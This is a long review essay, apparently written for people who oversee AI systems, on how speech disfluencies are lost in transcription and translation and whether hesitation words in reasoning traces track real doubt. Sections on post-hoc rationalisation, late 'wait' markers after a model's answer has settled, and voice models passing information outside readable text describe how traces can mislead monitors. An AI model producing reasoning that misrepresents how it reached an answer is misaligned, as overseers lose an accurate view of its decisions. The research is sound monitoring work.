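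Automatic transcription can lose very short sentences. *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of survey interviews held in virtual reality, reports that every recogniser tested missed at least 13% of one-word lines, most of which were ratings or a plain yes or no. Recognisers that first cut the recording into stretches of speech missed at most 1% of lines with ten or more words. In a conversation about which day to close a library, a missing "no" could make a rejected option look accepted. One recogniser designed for verbatim transcripts caught 64–78% of fillers, and none of the others caught more than 30%.

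Recognisers learn these habits from the transcripts in their training data. Wagner and colleagues trained copies of Whisper on different mixtures of verbatim and clean transcripts, then scored how well they transcribed disfluencies. When between 15% and 85% of the transcripts were verbatim, the copies wrote down hesitations only some of the time. With 10% verbatim transcripts, the score was only 2%. When the researchers labelled each training example as verbatim or clean, the score stayed at around 80% for every mixture, including the one with only 10% verbatim transcripts.

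A language model trained on transcripts gets a similar mixture, usually without labels. If it behaves like Whisper, a small share of verbatim speech might have almost no effect on how it normally writes, even if it has learned the style. This is only an analogy, because a speech recogniser has a recording to follow and a language model doesn't. But it suggests that developers who want a model to learn from verbatim speech should label that speech in the training data.

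Captioners also leave words out, because viewers have little time to read each line. Wagner and colleagues found that a standard collection of TED talk transcripts keeps repeated words but omits fillers and cut-off words. A company can undo some of this cleaning only if it has kept the audio. Wagner and colleagues also trained their model to use a recording to put disfluencies back into its clean transcript.

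### What translation loses

Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, tested what happens to disfluencies when software translates speech. To build their test set, Uh-Mazing, they chose 80 passages with many disfluencies from the Switchboard phone calls and had people translate them into eight languages, keeping the hesitations and repairs.

Human judges then marked 3,154 errors in translations by four systems. The most common error was leaving out a disfluency, which the systems did 1,098 times. They added a disfluency or changed its type only 446 times.

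To find out which disfluencies matter most, the team started with clean English transcripts and put back one type, or one combination of types, at a time. Four language models translated each version, and a program scored how well the translation matched its source. Adding fillers, or phrases such as "you know", made no measurable difference. Adding false starts and self-repairs lowered the score by 3 to 4 points.

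The score may be lower because the models dropped the abandoned words, leaving out part of the source, or because those words led them to mistranslate the rest of the sentence. The score doesn't distinguish between these two causes, and the scoring program was trained mainly on fluent translations. Still, the result suggests that translation is more likely to damage repairs than fillers, and repairs are more likely to show a speaker revising what they are saying.

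This may also affect English training data. The HPLT collection has 306 billion English tokens labelled as machine translation, almost ten times as many as in the "Spoken" class. Nobody seems to know how much of that translated text began as speech. The tests of disfluency types covered translation out of English, so the loss may differ in translation into English.

Züfle and colleagues also asked 18 people what emotions they noticed in the 80 passages. For each passage, some heard the recording, some read a transcript with the disfluencies and some read a clean one. Readers of clean transcripts agreed about the general kind of emotion 67% of the time, compared with about 61% for the others. They also rated fear and sadness as stronger. But when the answers were sorted another way, the transcripts with disfluencies had the largest share of negative emotions, so it isn't clear that cleaning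 makes speakers seem more negative overall.

The higher agreement is the more interesting result for someone overseeing a model. Readers of a clean transcript may agree with each other because it no longer contains anything they would disagree about, which doesn't make them right about the speaker. The experiment didn't measure how certain the speakers seemed or whether readers could follow their reasoning.

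### Models trained on one kind of web text

*Register Always Matters* also comes closest to measuring what transcribed speech does to a language model. The researchers trained twelve models with 1.71 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from a different class of text in the HPLT collection. The "Spoken" class was too small for this, so its model was trained on the same documents about three times. Earlier research suggests that up to four passes over the same text do little harm, and the researchers were reasonably confident that repetition hadn't distorted the result.

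The models answered nine sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as school science, everyday physics and social situations. The model trained on speech averaged 42.2%, eighth of the twelve, between the models trained on discussion forums (43.1%) and news (41.8%). The best of the twelve, trained on pages that both inform and instruct, scored 46.5%. A model trained on a random sample of the whole collection scored 45.7%. Guessing would score about 31%, so these gaps are larger than they look.

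The researchers then combined the classes that had done well and added others one at a time. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so each addition left fewer tokens for the other classes.

| Training mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions, and pages that both inform and instruct | 46.6% |
| The same, plus opinion | 47.5% |
| The same, plus narrative | 47.2% |
| The same, plus discussion forums | 46.4% |
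| The same, plus speech | 46.5% |

The researchers write that adding forums and speech caused significant drops, but their figures show a drop of almost one point when they added forums and none when they added speech. The last mixture was one-seventh speech, compared with 1% of the web, and scored a tenth of a point higher than the mixture before it, a difference too small to mean anything. The experiment shows that a small model trained only on speech does poorly, but it doesn't show that adding some speech to a good mixture does harm.

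Because the tests were multiple-choice, they provide almost no evidence about the reasoning a model writes out. A model trained on transcripts might choose the wrong option more often and still express more uncertainty in its written reasoning. Models this small are also poor at solving problems step by step, so any effect of training on speech would be hard to see in their written reasoning.

### Small models trained on conversation

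Researchers have also trained models on real conversation, though mostly to study how children learn language. In 2020, Pannitto and Herbelot did this with speech addressed to children, and a later group tested whether models trained on such speech could distinguish the senses of a word. In the BabyLM competition, participants train models on 10 million or 100 million words, more than half of them from conversations and speech to children. These projects were mainly about grammar and word meanings, and adults seldom work through hard problems when talking to toddlers.

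Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Evaluation of Conversational Language Competence in Data-Efficient LLMs*, used a similar approach to compare conversation with writing. For English and French, they trained one small model on about 10 million words of transcribed talk, one on a similar amount of Wikipedia text and one on a mixture. They did the same for Mandarin with about 5 million characters. They then gave the models pairs of passages, one from a real conversation and one they had altered, and tested whether the models assigned the real one a higher probability.

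In some pairs, the researchers replaced a word that links two remarks. For example, one speaker said "that's what i wanted to say" and then "but i didn't say", and the altered version had "then" in place of "but". In other pairs, they moved an "uh" or "um" elsewhere in the sentence.

The models trained on conversation did better in both tests, with one exception in Mandarin. Their advantage was clearest for words that show a speaker's attitude, such as "oh" and "well". It was smaller for "because", "but" and "so". The researchers' explanation was that people use these words in much the same way in speech and in writing.

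This result bears on whether conversation teaches reasoning, because choosing between "because" and "so" depends on which remark is the reason and which is the conclusion. An overseer would care about that ability. Biber found "because" about ten times as often in conversation as in academic prose, but the model trained on conversation had a smaller advantage on these pairs than that difference might lead one to expect. This suggests that a model can learn much of the distinction from an encyclopedia. The test is limited, though, since a model can often pick the right word from the words around it without following the argument.

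Neither kind of training text was clearly better on standard grammar tests. The English model trained on conversation did well on some extra questions about dialogue, such as whether "David" or "Math" is the better reply to "Who studies?" All these models fill in missing words and don't write long answers, so there were no reasoning traces to examine.

### Teaching a finished model to say "uh-huh"

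In *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models, including the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and Qwen-3, on transcribed dialogues. The dialogues were in English or Japanese, with about 150,000 utterances in each language. They wanted to see what the models learned about fillers and about backchannels, the small responses such as "uh-huh" that listeners make while someone else is talking.

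When the team asked the models to continue a conversation, the original Llama-3 hardly ever wrote a filler or a backchannel. After fine-tuning, the models generally used more of them and a wider variety, and their replies were closer to what the people in the recordings had said. Fine-tuning also changed the models' internal activity. Llama-3's patterns for different fillers and backchannels overlapped heavily before fine-tuning and were easier to tell apart afterwards.

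Llama-3's pretraining data almost certainly included some transcripts, yet the model didn't write the way people talk, even in the middle of a phone call. Further training on a fairly small set of dialogues was enough to change that. This fits the view that later training matters more than the pretraining corpus, at least for surface features of speech. A developer who wanted reasoning traces with more "ums" could probably get them without collecting millions of hours of recordings.

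Those "ums" would help an overseer only if they marked the doubtful steps, and the experiment didn't test whether they do. It compared the models' words with people's words in ordinary dialogue, where there was usually no right answer to check. Backchannels such as "uh-huh" are even less useful in a reasoning trace, because a model working alone has no other speaker to respond to.

### Thoughts written by a model

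Because people have recorded so little of their thinking, some developers train models on thoughts that a language model has reconstructed. Ishibashi and colleagues trained Google's Gemma2-9B further on scientific and legal texts with reconstructed thoughts placed before them, and compared it with a version trained further on the texts alone. The version trained with thoughts scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with gains of up to 8 points on the hardest questions. Training on texts from one field also helped with questions from others.

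*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* uses a slightly different method. A model reads a document and writes an expert-style analysis, which the developer adds to the end of the document. The researchers trained models on up to 100 billion tokens of such text and report that it made training about three times as data-efficient. A 3-billion-parameter model also improved by more than 10% on several difficult reasoning tests after post-training.

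These gains are large compared with any that researchers have shown from transcribed speech, and the supply of machine-written thoughts has no obvious limit. The gains also have a plausible explanation that doesn't depend on how people think. The answer to Wei's arithmetic problem is very hard to predict directly from the question, but each step is fairly easy to predict once the previous one is written down, whether or not a person ever took those steps.

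The objection is that a model invents the thoughts. Given the librarian's paragraph for the council, it might write that she first considered Fridays and rejected them because of a reading group. She actually considered Wednesdays, but her paragraph contains no evidence of that. The invented thought is sensible, and training on it might well improve a model's answers, but a collection of such texts records what a language model predicts reasoning to look like.

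This hardly matters to someone who only wants better answers, but it could matter a good deal to an overseer, because the model that writes the thoughts has usually seen the conclusion they must reach. When Ishibashi's model questioned whether a lemma followed from the definitions, the published proof already stated that it did, so the doubt was very unlikely to change the outcome. A model trained on millions of such passages might learn to raise a doubt and then settle it in favour of the conclusion it already leans towards. That would be the post-hoc rationalisation that Davies and Bearman describe, made more convincing by the added hesitation.

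A model trained on these texts, however, doesn't have the conclusion in front of it when it starts a new problem. It has to write the steps first, and they may help it reach the right answer, whatever their origin. The gains on hard questions are some evidence that they do. Those gains could also come partly from copying a stronger model that wrote the thoughts, but Ruan, Band and colleagues found that a small model could improve by training on thoughts it had written itself.

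These experiments mainly measured whether the answers were right, so they can't show whether the models learned to reason in writing or to justify their answers. Recorded speech has an advantage here, even after all the cleaning, because it can capture people's reasoning before they decide. When the librarian said "Wednesday?", she hadn't yet decided on Monday, so her objection to Wednesday could still change her mind.

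## Whether "wait" and "hmm" mean the same in a model as in a speaker

When a librarian considers Wednesday and then says "But no, the schools come then", she has rejected that day. Reasoning models also write phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me double-check" in their traces. But a model may have picked up these words from its training data, or kept them because they happened to accompany rewarded answers. In either case, it could write "wait" without being any more likely to change its answer. An overseer who takes the word as a sign of doubt assumes that it works as it does in people. Even in people, hesitation is not always reliable evidence of doubt.

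### People and models on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared people thinking aloud with models reasoning in text. They wrote 30 problems that need no expert knowledge: ten story problems with a clear answer, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. People recruited online thought aloud while solving randomly assigned problems, producing 1,346 transcripts. Fifteen open text models each solved every problem once, producing 450 traces. Software transcribed the recordings and probably dropped most of the "ums", so the comparison covers the content of people's reasoning more than their fluency.

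GPT-4.1 then scored 28 elements of reasoning in each transcript and trace as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). These elements included breaking a problem into parts, checking a step and judging one's own knowledge. The researchers adjusted the scores for length.

Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there. Part of this difference may arise because people tend to leave well-practised steps unsaid when they speak. People referred to their own situation and to the limits of what they knew more often than the models did.

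In one problem, a close friend is attentive in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant and the model Olmo-3-7B both concluded that the friends had different communication styles. The participant used 285 words and explained the hurt by saying "timely texting is important to me". The model used 744 words, beginning "Okay, so I need to figure out what's going on", as a person might, but then analysing "the two friends" as an outside observer.

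A larger difference appeared when the answers were wrong:

| Average score, 0 to 2 | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Going back to correct earlier steps | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

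People who got a problem wrong were much less coherent than those who got it right, and some said that they weren't good at that type of problem. The models' failed traces were almost as coherent as their successful ones, so a reader who judged reasoning by its coherence would notice many of the human failures but few of the models'. However, the failed model traces contained far less checking than the successful ones, so an overseer might learn more by looking for missing checks than for a hesitant tone.

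The study's design may explain some of the contrast. A paid volunteer who gives up halfway leaves an incoherent transcript and a wrong answer, whereas a model nearly always writes out a full solution. GPT-4.1 also judged both the coherence of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer, so a rambling reply could have lost marks on both. The models checked their work less on the open-ended problems, where there was nothing to recalculate, whether or not they reached a good answer. Compared with the story problems, people talked slightly more about their own limits on the open-ended ones, while models did so less.

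### A model imitating a student

The models in that comparison were reasoning for themselves, but Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, asked GPT-4.1 to imitate students' reasoning. They used recordings of 630 remarks by ten students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to act as a novice and produce the next one. In another version, they also gave it the problem, the student's earlier entries and the software's feedback.

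GPT-4.1's remarks were longer and more elaborate than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through the entire problem. Giving the model more background widened this difference.

The model also overestimated the students. When the researchers asked how likely a student was to get the next step right, its average estimate was 69% with little background and 83% with more. The students got about 36% of the steps right.

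"Alright, let me try" sounds like a student talking, but the text that follows it is a worked solution. A model can evidently combine the wording of speech with the structure of edited prose. Borchers and colleagues suspect this happens because models learn from solutions by experts, who leave out their frustration and false steps, though the experiment didn't test the cause. They expect faithful imitation to require fine-tuning on real think-aloud recordings.

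GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and its instructions were very brief. The experiment therefore measures how a model imitates a student by default, and a more detailed prompt might have produced better imitations. A smaller open model made the same mistakes.

### What the final answer leaves out

A model that reasons before answering produces a reasoning trace and a final answer, and the answer is much closer to edited prose. In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) compared the two by giving seven reasoning models 3,138 maths problems. Another model then divided the traces and answers into steps and labelled each by kind of thinking, using a classification from education research. "Evaluating", which covers checks and judgments, made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces and 5.4% in the answers. Almost three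 quarters of the steps in the answers recalled a fact or carried out a procedure.

In one of the problems, a mechanic charges $60 to repair a truck tyre and $40 for a car tyre. On Thursday he repairs six truck tyres and four car tyres for $520, and on Friday he repairs twelve car tyres for $480. The question is how much more he earned on the better day. The trace reaches the answer, $40, and continues "Wait, that seems straightforward. Let me double-check my calculations". It then repeats the sums and gets the same result. A typical final answer would give the sums once, without the check.

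Much like the town council, readers of the final answer get a conclusion and its support but can't tell which parts the author went back over. The model, however, writes this answer as a new text with the trace in view, rather than revising the trace. The researchers had also asked for a step-by-step solution, which encourages tidiness.

How much a reader loses depends on what the checks did. The mechanic's "wait" introduced a recalculation that could have caught an arithmetic mistake but not a misreading of the question, because the model repeated its sums without going back to the question.

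### "Wait" after a model has settled on its answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated when a trace stops affecting the answer. They cut a trace off after its first sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the answer and the model's confidence in it. They repeated this after each later sentence.

Confidence usually rose in one large jump, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. The model often had no firm answer before the jump, or favoured one that it later dropped, but its answer stayed the same from then on. A Gemma 4 model typically reached the boundary 13–23% of the way through its trace, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reached it 43–68% of the way through.

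The researchers also searched the first three words of each sentence for markers such as "wait", "but" and "check". "Wait" and "but" were among the most common markers both before and after the boundary. No marker shifted in the same direction in all three models tested, although "let's" was somewhat more common before the boundary in two of them. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "wait" whether the model's answer is still open.

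Some late "waits" may be real checks. The researchers could locate the boundary only in hindsight, by comparing each early answer with the final one. If a "wait" had led the model to overturn its answer, the boundary would have fallen after it, so the "waits" that come after the boundary are, almost by definition, the ones that overturned nothing. A check that changes nothing can still be worthwhile, as when people recheck a sum that turns out to be right.

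It is more informative to ask whether the later text could have changed the answer. Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on hard competition problems and then made the model answer again:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the boundary | Answer unchanged, alterations after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

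The text before the boundary clearly matters more, although the comparison exaggerates the difference a little. When the researchers altered the early numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have corrected them. When they altered half of the later numbers, more than a quarter of the answers changed even though the earlier reasoning was intact, so the later text has some influence, at least when it contradicts what came before. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling it useless, since it might help the model judge its confidence or handle a follow-up question.

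They also trained small detectors to identify from a model's internal activity when its answer had settled. On maths problems, the detector for gpt-oss-20b detected this within about two sentences of the boundary in 92% of traces. So the model's internal activity contains the information that an overseer might hope to get from "wait", though only someone with access to the network can read it.

### Whether a change of approach helps

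A model can write "wait" and carry on exactly as before, so it is useful to look separately at traces in which its approach changes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made such "aha moments" famous. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied them in more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models that they trained with rewards. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. GPT-4o judged that the model switched from one approach to another in about 6% of the traces.

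For the smallest model, traces in which it changed its approach were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. Much of that gap comes from mixing the tasks, because the model changed its approach most often in Rush Hour and solved almost none of those puzzles. On maths alone, the figures were 14% and 33%. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the maths gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. Models therefore change approach partly because a problem is hard, but attempts with a change still fail more often than other attempts at the same problem.

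On the crossword clues, the pattern was reversed. Of the traces that changed approach, 20% reached the right answer, compared with 10% of the others. That difference could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for some clues being easier than others.

They also added the word themselves after a model finished an attempt, writing "Wait, we need to reconsider", telling it to think step by step, and having it answer again. Accuracy on maths rose from 32% to 41%. The second attempt corrected about 51,000 wrong answers and changed about 24,000 right ones to wrong. Accuracy improved very little on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

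On maths problems, reconsidering was associated with failure when the model did it unprompted, but with better results when the researchers asked for it. These findings are compatible, since a model probably changes course on its own mainly when an attempt is already going badly. The researchers prompted it on every problem, including ones where a second look could easily fix a small mistake. Some of the improvement may also come just from having another try.

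People and models also differ in how long they keep going. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed data from people and reasoning models attempting puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer traces from the models. On the same puzzle, though, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces tended to be longer than their successful ones. Some people who failed had stopped after only a few moves, but others had worked at length.

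Wang also compared the wording of successful and failed traces, controlling for length, puzzle and model. The failed traces contained more markers such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", roughly one extra for every 400 words. On another task, a test of relational reasoning, the clearest signs of failure were repeated phrases and a narrower vocabulary. So "hmm" can be a mild sign that a model's reasoning is failing, but its reliability varies by task.

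### Hedges in traces as a warning of error

Even if single markers are unreliable, counting them across a whole trace might help to predict errors. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count two kinds of phrase. Hedges, such as "maybe" and "not sure", express doubt, while checks, such as "let me check" and "substitute back", do something about it. If a trace contains *h* hedges and *v* checks, its score is

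*h* / (*v* + 1)

A trace with four hedges and one check scores 2. A trace with four hedges and three checks scores 1, because the model seems to have followed up more of its doubts. A trace without hedges scores 0 however many checks it contains. The phrases differ between models, so the method builds a separate list for each model from 90 of its traces.

The researchers tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedge, and 96% of those led to the right answer, so the absence of hedges is a strong sign that an answer is right. The researchers' other figures imply that traces with hedges were right roughly three quarters of the time, so a hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong.

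This rule is much more useful for some models than for others. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces contained no hedge, and 98% of those were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven such traces, and four were right. For these two models and one other, the companies provide only summaries of the traces, which may have left out some hedges. Easy questions also tend to need less reasoning, which leaves fewer places to hedge, so the rule may partly identify easy questions.

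The hedge score predicts whether an answer is right slightly better than the length of the trace does. AUROC, a standard measure for comparing such signals, is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The hedge score averaged 0.75 and trace length averaged 0.70. Combining the hedge score with the model's stated confidence in its answer gave 0.79.

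Where the checks occur seems to matter as well as how many there are. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that traces were more often right when a model carried out a procedure and then evaluated the result, and more often wrong when it went back and forth between analysing the problem and evaluating. Their measurements of the kinds of thinking predicted errors only modestly, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.61 for length alone.

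### Hedges in explanations and answers

An overseer often has no reasoning trace to read, and a hedge may mean something different in other kinds of text. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) studied the short explanations that models give for their decisions. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers were doing in transcripts of maths lessons, such as repeating a student's words or asking for a reason, and explained each label. The researchers then trained a program to predict from the wording of an explanation whether the label was right, and it succeeded 81% of the time.

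Explanations for wrong labels contained more words such as "might" and "could", and more words that can suggest reflection, such as "think" and "realize". Explanations for right labels contained slightly more words such as "because" and "therefore".

One of their examples shows how a word count can mislead. A model wrongly labelled a remark, explaining that the teacher was restating more clearly a student's point that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" because the object was floating. The researchers treat "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty. But "might" is part of the idea the teacher was discussing, and the explanation expresses no doubt about the label. It also contains "because", which the study associates with right answers. The statistical pattern can still be useful across thousands of explanations, but someone reading a single explanation needs to check whose doubt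 a word like "might" expresses, and what the doubt is about.

Hedges are much less informative in ordinary answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response is to ask which chief is meant. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time when the detail was missing, and answered the rest of the time.

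Across the clear and incomplete versions of the questions, the models hedged in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of only 0.56. They didn't reliably hedge more in wrong answers to the incomplete questions than in wrong answers to the clear ones, even though the incomplete questions made them guess which person was meant.

These results don't contradict the findings on traces. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely and turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible. A short answer has room for perhaps one hedge, compared with dozens in a long trace. The drop in evaluating steps that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues measured also suggests that some doubts in the trace never reach the answer. But no experiment here tracked individual doubts from trace to answer, so it isn't clear how often a model hedges in its reasoning and then answers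 without a hedge.

### How evenly a trace spreads information

A trace might also resemble thinking aloud in how it spreads information, whatever words it uses. Wei guessed that o1's reasoning spreads new information more evenly than ordinary web text does. Linguists have a similar idea about human language, called uniform information density, which holds that people tend to spread information evenly.

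In information theory, an unpredictable word carries more information than a predictable one. If a reader gives the next word a probability *p*, its information in bits is

*I* = −log₂ *p*

A word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of information, and one with a probability of 1/32 carries 5 bits. One way to measure how unevenly a text spreads information across its words is the variance, the average squared difference between each word's information and the mean for the text.

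Suppose that a solution consists of three steps and an answer, each a single word. If the steps come first, each word might be fairly easy to predict from the ones before it. If the answer comes first, it is hard to predict, but the steps are then easier because the reader knows where they lead. With invented probabilities, the two orders might compare like this:

| | Answer | Each step | Total | Variance |
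|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps first | 1/4, or 2 bits | 1/4, or 2 bits | 8 bits | 0 |
| Answer first | 1/32, or 5 bits | 1/2, or 1 bit | 8 bits | 3 |

Both versions contain 8 bits, but the answer-first version puts more than half of them into one word. These numbers illustrate Wei's objection to published solutions.

Several of the experiments above bear on Wei's guess, though none compares reasoning traces with web text. Scalena and colleagues come closest to contradicting it. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so a single sentence usually did much to settle the answer. But they measured how much each sentence changed the model's answer, whereas Wei was guessing about how predictable each word is. A decisive sentence, such as the last line of a long calculation, can consist entirely of predictable words.

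d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did measure how uncertain their models were about each next word. They then averaged the results over each trace, which removes the information about evenness. In the invented example, both versions average 2 bits per word. The averages were useful for another purpose, since asking the models to reconsider helped most when they had been most uncertain.

Borchers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's remarks followed more smoothly from the previous text than students' remarks did. This doesn't clearly support Wei, because they measured similarity of meaning and compared the model with people talking, whereas Wei had in mind the polished text that makes up most of the web.

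A repetitive passage can also be extremely even while adding almost no information, because once a model has written the same phrase several times, each repetition is very easy to predict. Wang found more repetition in failed traces on the task about relations. Low variance could therefore come from reasoning that proceeds in manageable steps or from a model that is stuck repeating itself.

A direct test of Wei's guess would compare traces with published solutions to the same problems and report both the average and the variance of information per word. A separate model should do the scoring, because a model can usually predict its own wording more easily than text written by people.

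## Where models built for voice do their reasoning

A model that answers in text can write a long reasoning trace while the user waits, but a model in a spoken conversation has much less time and may not need to write anything before it speaks. Suppose the librarian asks a voice assistant which day her library should close, and it says Monday. Whether anyone can later read the reasoning behind that answer depends on how the developers built the assistant.

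### Four designs

The oldest design is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a text model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. The text model can write out its reasoning as it would in a typed chat, so the whole trace exists as text, and the synthesiser voices only the answer. The weakness of this design is that transcription loses the speaker's tone and emotion, as 吕 (2026) notes in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. If the librarian sounded doubtful about closing at all, that doubt would be missing from the text model's input.

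An audio-native model handles sound as speech tokens, which are short codes that a decoder can turn back into audio. Developers usually build one from a text model. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that speech tokens are hard for the text model to predict because they are new to it. Most developers therefore have the model write the words of a phrase before it produces the sound.

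Moshi, an open model from 2024, writes text in a stream parallel to its speech, called its inner monologue. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (Shih, Raj and colleagues, 2025) describes Moshi as working in steps, 12.5 of them a second. At each step it takes in a slice of the user's audio, writes one text token and produces a slice of its own audio. Moshi takes far more steps than it speaks words, so most of the text tokens are blanks that keep the words in time with the audio. The other tokens normally spell out the words Moshi is about to say and contain no reasoning.

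Other developers divide the work between a "thinker", which writes text, and a "talker", which turns the text into speech tokens. Despite its name, the thinker by default writes only the words of the answer. GLM-4-Voice is a single model that does both jobs, alternating between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens so that the text stays ahead of the sound.

A few models predict speech tokens with little or no text, so they leave no written record of their words unless someone transcribes the audio.

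| Design | Text the system writes | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser, text model, synthesiser | The user's words, any trace, the answer | Yes, if the text model reasons before answering |
| Speech model with a parallel text stream | The words it is about to say | Only if developers train it to add some |
| Thinker and talker | The words it is about to say | Only if developers train the thinker to add some |
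| Speech tokens alone | Little or none | None, unless the model reasons aloud |

Even where a trace exists, it may be incomplete. Some talkers receive part of the thinker's internal activity as well as its text, so information can pass from the thinker to the talker without appearing in words.

### How developers make speech-text training data

Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, describe how they prepared the data for SpeLangy, an Apple model with 3.8 billion parameters. They started with a text model and more than 10 million hours of audio from the web. Software identified who was speaking when, filtered the recordings by language, transcribed them and cut them into chunks paired with their transcripts. The researchers found that training worked best when each sequence strictly alternated, with one chunk as audio and the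 next as text. The model then has to continue in text what it has just heard, and in speech what it has just read.

Short chunks worked better than long ones. The model answered 40.7% of spoken multiple-choice questions correctly with chunks averaging 5 seconds, and 37.6% with chunks averaging 19 seconds. Random guessing would get 25% right.

The team also generated speech from written text. For a collection called Krist, a language model extracted and lightly rewrote the text of web pages, and synthetic voices read it aloud, producing 4.6 million hours of audio. For another collection, Quest, GPT-4o answered questions found on web pages and wrote out a chain of thought for each, which produced another 0.9 million hours. Adding Krist to the web audio raised the score on spoken questions by less than one point, while adding Quest raised it by seven. The researchers suggest that Quest helped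 because its format matches the tests.

The number of hours is therefore a poor measure of how much spontaneous speech a voice model has learned from. Krist is mostly edited prose read aloud, and Quest contains reasoning that a text model wrote. But with the recordings from the web, the model receives an "um" in the chunks of sound even if the transcript leaves it out. A voice model could in principle learn from hesitations that never reach a text model, but Udandarao and colleagues tested only whether its answers were right.

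### Why silence matters

OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* points out that people in conversation take turns within a fraction of a second. In OpenAI's earlier voice systems, a small program guessed when the user had finished speaking, and the language model could begin only after that guess. If the model then reasons before it answers, the wait becomes much longer.

*Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (Woo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical wait of about 8 seconds when a 7-billion-parameter model finished reasoning before a second model began to put the result into spoken language. In an experiment by Meta, the average wait was nearly 13 seconds. Someone reading a screen can watch the reasoning trace appear or look at something else during the wait, but a caller who hears 13 seconds of silence may think the line has gone dead.

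Some developers want to turn the reasoning off. In the forum thread *Gpt-realtime-2 set reasoning_effort to none or very low*, one complains that reasoning voice models always add seconds of delay for thinking the task doesn't need, and asks how to disable it. Researchers have mostly tried to keep the reasoning and hide the delay.

### Reasoning while the user is still speaking

Moshi's text stream is nearly empty while the user talks, and Shih and colleagues used that space for reasoning. They first trained Moshi to write a reasoning trace after the question ended, with markers to separate it from the answer. They also trained it to transcribe the user's speech into the same stream in real time.

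Across five sets of reasoning questions, this raised accuracy to an average of 2.4 times the original. On easy school science questions, the score rose from 30.2% to 77.7%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, it rose only from 8.7% to 16.1%. Much of the improvement came from writing down the question, since the science score was 55.8% when the researchers left that part out of the training. Moshi evidently reasoned better about words it had written than about sound alone.

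The next step was to start the trace before the end of the question. Someone who asks "What is the capital of France is it New York or Paris?" has said enough by the word "France". In many other questions, the last word is essential. To find the right moment, the researchers had a language model estimate how likely the correct reasoning and answer were after each word of the question. They defined the completeness of a question after *p* words as

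ζ(*p*) = 1 − *D*(*p*) / *D*(0)

Here *D*(*p*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the estimates after *p* words differ from those after the whole question, and *D*(0) is its value before the question begins. If the divergence starts at 20 and has fallen to 1 by the word "France", the completeness is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. The researchers used 0.95 as one of several thresholds for moving the reasoning earlier in the training examples.

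Models trained this way often failed to revise their reasoning when the rest of the question changed the problem. So the researchers sampled several responses to each question and trained the model to prefer the correct ones with short traces. They report that this cut the delay by 70% without losing accuracy.

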